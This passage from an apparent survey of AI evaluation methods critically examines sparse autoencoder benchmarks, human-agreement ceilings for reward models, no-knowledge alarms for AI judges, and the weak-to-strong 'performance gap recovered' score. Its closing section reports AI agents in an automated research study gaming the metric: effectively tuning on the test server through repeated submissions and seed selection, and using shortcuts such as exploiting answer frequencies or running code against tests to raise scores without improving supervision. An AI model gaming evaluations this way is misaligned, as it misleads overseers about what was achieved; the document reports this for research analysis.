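The test favoured SAEs in one respect, because its concepts came from the SAEs' own lists of feature labels. But inexpensive language models had written those labels, and Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels for the SAEs' poor results. The table supports this explanation for detection, where using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did almost as well, though, so the detection test was probably too easy to reveal much about a model's internals.

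Choosing features this way did not improve steering. A feature that is active when a concept appears in a text may not make the model write about that concept, so other features might have steered better.

### The 113-dataset probing study

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the text from the model's activations. An SAE can't add information to the activations, but it might arrange the information so that a probe needs less data to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

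The researchers trained five kinds of baseline classifier directly on the activations, with ten settings for each. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two scores shows what someone who already has good simple methods would gain from an SAE.

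With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts (AUROC 0.99) but much less well after the researchers translated the texts into French (0.64).

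Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every word of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last word. They then trained a baseline probe that learned which words to attend to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore depended on the weaker baseline.

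After this study and AxBench, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues were more cautious, noting that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly, so their results don't show that SAE features are wrong.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual measures of SAE quality depend on what an SAE learns. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three handicapped versions:

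- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated).
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate each feature stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

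To test interpretability, the researchers had one language model describe a feature and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For probing, they used a classifier that relied on the single best feature for each concept. For causal editing, they changed some of the features for a word such as "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed the city in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

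The best handicapped version scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These results came from different versions, however, as the figures for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
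| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No handicapped version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

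The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction learned in training. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Most of each score doesn't seem to depend on learning the right directions.

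The SAE's probing score of 0.72 is 0.22 higher than guessing, which gets 0.50, but only 0.03 higher than an SAE whose directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the result as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that two of them could reward worse SAEs.

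One of these, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The tester switches off the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the features for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. When the tester switched off 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, so by these measures an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

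Chanin also built artificial activations from known features so he could include a perfect SAE in the test. Even at the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

The other measures were better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers make with them. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He estimated that on the single-feature probing test Korznikov and colleagues used, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is slightly smaller than that, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which makes their figures less noisy.

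The most reliable measure was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, where a difference of 0.004 is enough to tell two SAEs apart. Even with this measure, close variants of the same SAE design were hard to separate. In a test of four such variants, Chanin could confidently distinguish the differences from chance on only seven of 34 scores. A developer who ran the other tests once would often have picked a different winner with a different random seed.

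### The attempt to reverse AxBench

Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features they had selected and relabelled, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA had scored about 0.6 there, and SAEs 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting still did better than their SAE steering. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's full title, which says that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines".

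They made several changes to the AxBench procedure:

1. They took labels from people instead of a language model. They ran the model on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and matched each feature to the user-supplied tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted the posts where it was active.
2. They dropped rare tags and kept only features that scored well on a measure of how strongly a feature affects the model's output. From the rest, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.
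3. They set the feature to a fixed value, which researchers call clamping, instead of adding its direction to the activations.
4. They tried 20 strengths for each feature, and used 20 instructions where AxBench had used ten.

Jørgensen and Hansen also believed that AxBench had used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose a strength for each concept. Clamping probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because it lowered the SAEs' average score from 0.165 to 0.088 when Wu and colleagues tried it.

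Better labels and the choice of features are more likely explanations. Features that the new procedure selected steered better than random ones even with their old labels. But dropping unsuitable features may not be enough on its own. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which features will steer well and applies it to existing AxBench results for Gemma 2 2B. The filter improved on the unfiltered score of 0.140 by an average of 23% across different shares of concepts kept, which would be about 0.17. LoRA scored 0.641 on the same model and layer. The two results are compatible because this filter was much less selective than keeping 50 matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features.

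The selection also changes what the comparison tests. In AxBench, the researchers named a concept and each method had to steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that best matched some tag, and left out concepts without a good feature. An overseer who wants to make a model less deceptive needs a method that works for deception, even if other concepts have better features.

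Jørgensen and Hansen did not test all the baselines on the same concepts. They reran prompting on the new concepts with the same instructions, and its score rose as well, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. They took the LoRA scores from AxBench, which had tested LoRA on the old concepts at different layers. LoRA might also have done better on simpler concepts. In AxBench, LoRA was the weakest of the fine-tuning methods, and LoReFT scored about 0.77 on the same model. A fair comparison would require training LoRA, LoReFT and difference in means on the tagged posts and testing them on the same tags.

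To guard against overfitting, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on a held-out layer, where it also worked. But they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs. They also found signs that the judge missed some successes. When they steered a model towards ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney, it wrote that he had started life as a "mousey-looking bird", but the judge scored the answer zero on whether it included the concept.

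Their study is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE features can do. It does not show that SAEs steer better than fine-tuning, and prompting remains ahead in both studies.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they test the wrong use of SAEs. In steering and probing, someone names the concept in advance, and many methods work well on a named concept. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. An SAE's features provide a list of candidate concepts, which a prompt or a probe can't easily produce.

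Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two datasets by examining SAE features. One feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and through it they noticed that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled many such sentences as correct. Another responded mainly to punctuation, and from it they learned that the AI-written texts in a second dataset were more likely than the human ones to end in a full stop. They later found that logistic regression could have revealed both problems, and concluded that SAEs had no special advantage.

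That conclusion doesn't fully answer Peng and colleagues, because the researchers already knew what to look for when they ran the baseline. Although the baseline could confirm the discovery, it might not have led anyone to make it.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested discovery more directly by comparing two ways to find unexpected differences in behaviour between two models, such as a harmful tendency that a new version has picked up. One method looked for differences in SAE features, and the other had a language model describe differences in plain words. An improved version of the plain-language method did about as well as the SAE method and usually described more abstract differences.

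The SAE and the language model could score equally and still find different things. If the SAE finds harmful tendencies that the language model misses, an overseer should use both, even if neither is better on average.

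## Estimating a ceiling from human disagreement

Monteiro Paes and colleagues could calculate a ceiling for training methods because they took a reward model as the standard. That approach can't set a ceiling for the reward model itself, which is meant to predict what people prefer. The usual substitute is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people give the same item the same label.

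### Why people treat agreement as the limit

Suppose two labellers compare the same pairs of answers and choose the same answer 73% of the time. It seems to follow that a reward model can't agree with them more often than they agree with each other, which would make 73% its ceiling. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes this as a long-held assumption in language research. An early version appears in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, in which seven people marked the noun phrases in a set of sentences. The paper treated their scores against a reference set as an upper bound for any system trained on their work.

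This reasoning overlooks that a model can agree with a labeller more often than another labeller would. Every labeller makes slips and has some unusual tastes, so when two labellers compare their choices, the quirks of both lower the agreement. If a model always gives the most popular answer, only the labeller's quirks lower the agreement between them.

### From an agreement rate to a range

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability

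$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A model can best match a random person's choice between A and B by always giving the more popular answer. It then matches with probability m = max(p, 1−p), where p is the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, two random people agree 68% of the time, but the model matches a random person 80% of the time.

The best match rate for a pair of answers is never lower than the agreement rate, because

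$$m-a=(2m-1)(1-m)\ \ge\ 0$$

The two are equal only if people are unanimous or evenly split. Solving the first equation for m gives (1 + √(2a−1))/2.

A real test contains many pairs with different splits, and researchers often know only the average agreement, A. The formula for m is concave in a, so for a given average, the ceiling is highest when people agree equally often on every pair. The ceiling for the whole test therefore lies in this range:

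$$A\ \le\ \text{ceiling}\ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For A = 0.73, the ceiling is between 73% and about 84%. These are the patterns of disagreement that produce each end:

| Pattern | Agreement between two people | Best match with one person | Best match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% split evenly | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Every pair split 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% | 93% |

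So the usual assumption is correct only if people split evenly on every pair they disagree about. If most pairs have a somewhat more popular answer, a model can do better.

The last column shows what happens if researchers have three people label each pair and score the model against the majority vote. With an 84–16 split (p = 0.84), the majority picks the popular answer with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p), or about 93%, because one dissenter can no longer decide the label. On evenly split pairs, the majority vote is as unpredictable as a single person's label.

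A fair comparison between models and people has to score both against the same labels. With the same 84–16 split, one person matches the majority of three others only 79% of the time, but the figure rises to 86.5% if that person's own vote counts toward the majority. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that two people labelling the same items had a Cohen's kappa of 0.737, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also reports that the best models approached this level, but it measured them against the human consensus, which is probably easier to match than one person.

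Collecting a third label for each pair doesn't narrow the range, because three people would be unanimous on 59.5% of pairs under either pattern in the table. A fourth label does help, because four people would split two against two on about 20% of pairs under the first pattern and 11% under the second. Researchers could collect four labels on a sample of their data to see roughly where the ceiling lies.

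### How published figures compare

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that its reward models predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. The reward models could still have had room to improve, because the ceiling given by the formula was between 73% and 84%. For labellers whose choices had not been in the training data, accuracy was 69.6%, which leaves a gap of 3 to 14 points.

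People agree somewhat more on other data. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives 80% agreement for MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, which would put the ceiling between 80% and 89%. Voters could also declare a tie, but this barely changes the range.

Models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, and an automated pipeline agreed with them on 95.7%. The formula puts the ceiling between 92.6% and 96.2%, so the pipeline was probably close to it. This doesn't show that the pipeline was a better judge than the experts, since a program that predicted the most common expert label would score about the same.

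In *Learn2Agree* (2021), a model labelling the protective movements of people with chronic pain agreed with the annotators slightly more than the best annotator agreed with the others (1.055 against 1.045 on the paper's scale). On another medical dataset, the model did worse than the best annotator. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% and people 57% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

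Low agreement among annotators makes a test less informative. According to a calculation in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, if the chance of matching each reference label is about 60%, almost nobody will score above 80% on a test of 100 items. An expert and a novice could then get similar scores, and a small difference in score between two reward models would mean little.

All these ceilings are limits on agreement with people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes such agreement from accuracy against an unseen true label, and says that many earlier studies confused the two. If every question has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it 84% of the time, a model that was always right would match a single labeller only 84% of the time, and its score would not show that it was perfect.

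### TASTE and its 77%

AI safety research has no answer key, and developers want to know whether models can judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

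Each label in the benchmark is one researcher's opinion. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and one researcher labeled 38 of them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models may have done no better than chance.

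Baig and colleagues put the accuracy of human experts at 77%, but they had to estimate this figure indirectly. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other suitable researcher had scored both. So they did the following:

1. For each proposal, they took the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label.
2. They picked one of those two researchers at random and used that person's score.
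3. They counted the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one and checked whether this matched the label.

The result matched on 77.4% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% estimate may be too low or too high. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates agreement because some researchers score more generously than others, which adds noise when the two scores come from different people. But they also used the same data to check which filters raised agreement, so the winner's curse may have inflated the figure. The estimate also depended on which pairs they dropped, and ranged from 70% to 82% when they dropped pairs at random instead.

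Whatever the exact figure, it isn't a ceiling. The labels come from researchers who felt strongly confident, while the people compared with them could have any level of confidence. Suppose the confident researchers pick the more popular proposal 90% of the time and the others do so 84% of the time. The two groups would agree on about 77% of pairs, but a model that always picked the more popular proposal would match 90% of the labels. If the confident researchers always picked it too, the model could score 100%. A future model could therefore score 85% on TASTE without being superhuman or having seen the answers.

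The 77% also comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before the discussions, strongly confident researchers who saw a two-point gap agreed with others on 59% of pairs drawn from different questions, compared with 79% afterwards. Fable 5 scored 69% on the benchmark's pairs of this kind. However, the 59% comes from a different, larger set of pairs whose labels were probably less reliable. It therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 beats a researcher working alone, and the benchmark doesn't show that Fable 5 does worse.

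If Fable 5 scored 69% on those 74 pairs and 60% overall, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. In each of these 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so part of the gap between models and people may come from how the models read the task rather than from poor research judgement.

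Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. A model that reliably scored below chance would have learned something about the researchers' taste, since reversing its answers would beat guessing. With 92 pairs, though, a score has to fall below about 40% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the repeated proposals lower that threshold further.

### When people disagree because they want different things

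The range from 73% to 84% assumes that the model doesn't know whose choice it is predicting. This assumption matters little if people disagree because they make random mistakes, but a lot if they have different values.

Suppose again that every pair splits people 84 to 16. This could happen because everybody has the same taste but makes a mistake 16% of the time, or because 84% of people always choose one way and 16% always choose the other. Two people agree 73% of the time in both cases. But if researchers show the same pair to the same person twice, the careless labellers will repeat their choice only 73% of the time, while the people with fixed tastes will always repeat it. A model given each labeller's identity can't predict more than 84% of the careless labellers' choices, but it could predict 100% of the others'.

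Real disagreements are a mixture. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement. About 32% came from misreading a proposal, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. More time and better writing would presumably remove most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. These questions have right answers, but nobody may know them yet. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. More careful reading wouldn't settle that. (The rest were ambiguities about the question or had other causes.)

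Some people object, with good reason, that a single ceiling for everyone is meaningless if disagreement reflects values. In the example with fixed tastes, a reward model that reaches the 84% ceiling always predicts the majority's choices correctly and always gets the minority's wrong. A developer who only compared the model's score with the ceiling would think the work was finished.

#### Separate ceilings for each group

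One reply is to calculate a ceiling for each group. Suppose 90% of one group prefers A and 90% of another, equally large group prefers B. Across the whole population, two people agree half the time and the ceiling is 50%, the same as if everyone had chosen at random. Within each group, two people agree 82% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. The group ceilings show that each group has a strong preference that a method could learn.

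Researchers have to choose the groups, however, and a poor choice can hide the pattern. If they divide these people by age and both views are equally common at every age, each group's ceiling will still be 50%. Small groups also need many more labels for a reliable estimate. Group ceilings are most useful when the model can give different groups different answers. A chatbot can adapt its tone to the user, but a developer may need one policy on whether the chatbot should help with a dangerous request.

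#### Predicting the distribution of answers

Another reply is to ask the model what share of people would choose each answer, instead of asking it for a single answer. *Counting on Consensus* makes the related recommendation that developers check automatic judges against a range of human perspectives, not just one reference set, because disagreement can reflect real ambiguity.

Reward models already predict such shares, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in scores into a probability. Researchers can measure the quality of these predictions by their squared error. If the model gives probability q to a person choosing A, the error is (1−q)² if the person does and q² if not. The best prediction is q = p, with an average error of p(1−p). Because two people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1−p), the lowest possible average error over the whole test is

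$$\frac{1-A}{2}$$

When the agreement rate A is 0.73, the best possible squared error is 0.135, however the disagreement is spread across pairs. The agreement rate gives only a range for the best accuracy. If every pair split 84 to 16, a model that always predicted the popular answer with certainty would have a squared error of 0.16, and one that always predicted 50% would have 0.25. Squared error therefore rewards a model for giving some probability to the minority answer. The 0.135 figure still assumes that the model has no information about who is choosing.

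*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar idea to research proposals. It compares a population of proposals written by AI agents with the papers a research community published in 2026, rather than comparing a model's choices with one researcher's. The agents could use only literature from 2025 or earlier. Their more than 90,000 proposals fell well short of matching the community's papers, and the gap was larger in concrete approaches than in choice of direction.

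A mismatch with a community might only mean that the models had found good ideas that people had overlooked. *IdeaTaste* checked this with a blinded expert review. Proposals with ideas found in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weaker. But the reviewers may have shared the community's tastes and undervalued ideas for the same reasons that nobody had pursued them.

Neither reply settles what a model should do when people want different things. Even if developers could predict everyone's choices perfectly, they would still have to pick a rule for combining them and face the problems of cycles and distortion described earlier.

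### What disagreement can prove without an answer key

If each question has a right answer, then when two judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the answer. If they disagree on 30% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is right on no more than 85% of items.

Corrada-Emmanuel turned this reasoning into what he calls a no-knowledge alarm. The user sets a standard, such as that every judge must be right more than half the time on each type of answer. A program then goes through every possible answer key, described by how many items have each answer, and checks whether all the judges could have met the standard given their recorded verdicts. If no answer key allows this, the alarm goes off. It never gives a false alarm, because it goes off only when the verdicts logically rule out that every judge met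 the standard. It also doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent.

Such an alarm would be useful to an overseer who can't check a model's work. If a developer needs two automated judges to each be at least 90% accurate and they disagree on 30% of cases, the developer can tell without checking any cases that at least one judge isn't accurate enough, but not which one. One judge might be perfect and the other right 70% of the time, or both might be right 85% of the time.

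If two judges disagree on 30% of the items in a test with two possible answers, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Exactly one judge is right about each item on which they disagree, so the average is 15% if both are wrong about everything else and 85% if both are right. Although a high disagreement rate can prove that judges are bad, a low one doesn't show that they are good, because they may agree on wrong answers.

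The alarm detects disagreement between judges, so it will not go off if they all make the same mistakes, however many there are. The three judges that praised an investor pitch for a banned tutoring business did not disagree on that point, so an alarm could not have detected their mistake. A fourth judge that knew about the ban would have disagreed with them, but the alarm could not have shown that the fourth judge was right.

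An answer key doesn't automatically solve this, since the people who wrote it can also be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore suggests treating a proposed key as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only once the key is included, either the key or one of the judges is wrong. He adds that the questions might have no right answers. Where people disagree because of their values, an alarm can go off even though nobody has made a mistake.

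The same limits apply to efforts to make labellers agree more. In TASTE, agreement among strongly confident researchers judging proposals for the same question rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% afterwards. Across all confidence levels, it fell from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from the other discussion pair, so partners persuading each other can't by itself explain the rise. But all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they shared a mistaken view of which research would reduce the risks from AI, their agreement could have risen to 100% without revealing the mistake.

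## Scores that report the share of a gap closed

Agreement between labellers can only give a ceiling for predicting their labels. If a task has right answers, researchers can instead estimate a ceiling by training a model on those answers and testing it. They can then report how much of the distance to that ceiling another method covers. The best-known score of this kind is performance gap recovered (PGR):

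$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. "Weak" is the weaker model's test score, "student" is the strong model's score after training on those labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on the true labels. If these scores are 60, 65 and 70, the student has recovered half of the gap between the weak score and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%.

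### Weak models as supervisors

The measure was introduced at OpenAI by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They expected that people would one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such system existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the advanced system:

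1. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels to get the ceiling.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large model may already be able to do the task. The labels would then only need to show which task people wanted, which they could do even with some errors.

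The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task most relevant to RLHF. PGR on that task was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF might work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

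One simple improvement was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made little difference or did harm on some datasets, especially when the two models were close in size.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, the large models had probably seen similar questions in their initial training, whereas a superhuman model might have to apply knowledge that no human text contains. Second, future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including people's mistakes, because they learn from human writing. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models, so it may have been less likely to copy its supervisor's errors.

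### A ceiling that depends on training

The ceiling in a PGR is the score that one training procedure achieved with true labels, and a better procedure might score higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore overstates what a PGR of 1 means when it describes it as "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver". If more careful training on the true labels had raised the ceiling in the example from 70 to 80, the same student would have had a PGR of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Researchers who want a high PGR therefore have as little reason to tune the ceiling as to tune a baseline.

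The ceiling also needs to be remeasured when a new method would improve the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues tried giving the student extra training on chat transcripts without ratings. This improved its reward modelling, but it also improved models that learned from true labels. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same training, because the old ceiling would have made the improvement look larger than it was. PGR still rose by about 10–20%.

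*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that the usual ceiling is too low for another reason, which is that the weak supervisor may know things the strong model doesn't. It tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with these average results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
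| Usual ceiling (strong model trained on true labels) | 86.3% |
| Higher ceiling, including what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

Based on these averages, the student recovered 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling but only 33% of the gap to the higher one. But the higher ceiling may be unattainable. To reach it, a student would have to combine everything the two models get right, which requires knowing which one is correct whenever they disagree.

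Some evidence suggests that students learn from what only the supervisor knows. On questions that the supervisor got right and the usual ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. But two training runs of the same model often differ on borderline questions, so some of those right answers may be due to chance.

A developer with a few true labels could also evaluate a student without knowing the ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes training the strong model on those labels and dividing its error by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the errors are 20% and 16%, the ratio is 1.25, and using the weak supervisor was worthwhile. If the ratio is below 1, training on the few true labels would have been better. A student with a PGR of 80% could still have a ratio below 1.

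### Small gaps and scores above 100%

Dividing by a small gap magnifies every error in the three scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of σ, the errors are independent, and the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is g. The standard error of the PGR is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{g}\sqrt{1+\text{PGR}^2+(1-\text{PGR})^2}$$

The three terms under the root come from errors in the student's score, the ceiling and the supervisor's score. With a standard error of one point on each and a true PGR of 50%, the results are:

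| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Change in PGR if the student gains one point | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 5 points | 20 points | 24 points |

The real uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller, because researchers test all three models on the same questions, and a hard set of questions lowers all three scores.

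The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when it repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It measured performance by AUROC, where 1 is perfect. On four of its 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. If the supervisor had scored 0.9992 and the ceiling 0.9996, a student's PGR would have been −50% at 0.9990 and 150% at 0.9998, although both scores are nearly perfect. EleutherAI left these four datasets out. PGR was above zero on all the other 21, which is good evidence that the basic effect is real.

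Its attempts to improve on simple weak-to-strong training mostly failed. The confidence method from Burns and colleagues did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. The original experiments had also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes, so this result doesn't contradict the large gains with GPT-4.

If the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the ratio stops making sense. For example, a student that scored lower than both would get a PGR above 100%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) leaves PGR blank in such cases.

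PGR can also exceed 100% when the ceiling is higher than the supervisor's score. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 120.5%, 121.3% and 126.8% on mathematics problems. The method first trains the student only on questions that the supervisor answers consistently. The student then answers the remaining questions, and its most consistent answers go into a second round of training.

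In the first of these cases, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the ceiling was 80.4% and the student scored 81.5%. The student beat the ceiling by about 15 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be luck. The 126.8% came from a test of only 500 problems. The supervisor solved 57 of them and the ceiling model solved 98, so each extra problem the student solved added 2.4 points to the PGR.

Shi and colleagues recognised that a small gap could make PGR unreliable, so they tested 13 versions of this student again on 5,000 problems. Seven versions had a PGR above 100% on the small test, but only three did on the large one, and a different version came first. The score of 126.8% fell to 107.2%. They concluded that the small test was representative enough, which seems fair for the overall pattern but not for choosing between versions with similar scores.

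Three results stayed above 100%, so luck may not be the whole explanation. The supervisors were already extensively trained chat models, and they wrote out their reasoning step by step. Their best solutions may have been better training material than the dataset's own, in which case the "ceiling" was not the highest possible score.

PGR also does not measure how accurate the student is. The student with a PGR of 126.8% got 78% of the problems wrong. In another of Shi and colleagues' tests, a student with a PGR of 90% got only 27% wrong.

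### AI agents that search for a higher PGR

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents did weak-to-strong research by themselves. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked with a small supervisor model (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a stronger student model (Qwen3-4B-Base). The models' task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared their findings in a forum and sent predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

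Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

This result is striking, but the agents had advantages. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents started with working versions of the baselines and could invent new methods. The comparison shows that a large automated search can find much better methods than a week of manual tuning, but it does not show that an agent does better research per hour.

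The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore subject to the winner's curse. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the server, and used it to train the next generation.

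The ceiling may have favoured the agents too. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 trained models. Combining models usually gives better results than using one, whatever labels they are trained on. If the ceiling came from a single model, part of the gap closed because the agents used 16. A fairer ceiling would then combine 16 models trained on true labels.

#### Shortcuts

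Some agents raised their scores without improving weak supervision. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On a coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be correct. Others ran the code against tests.

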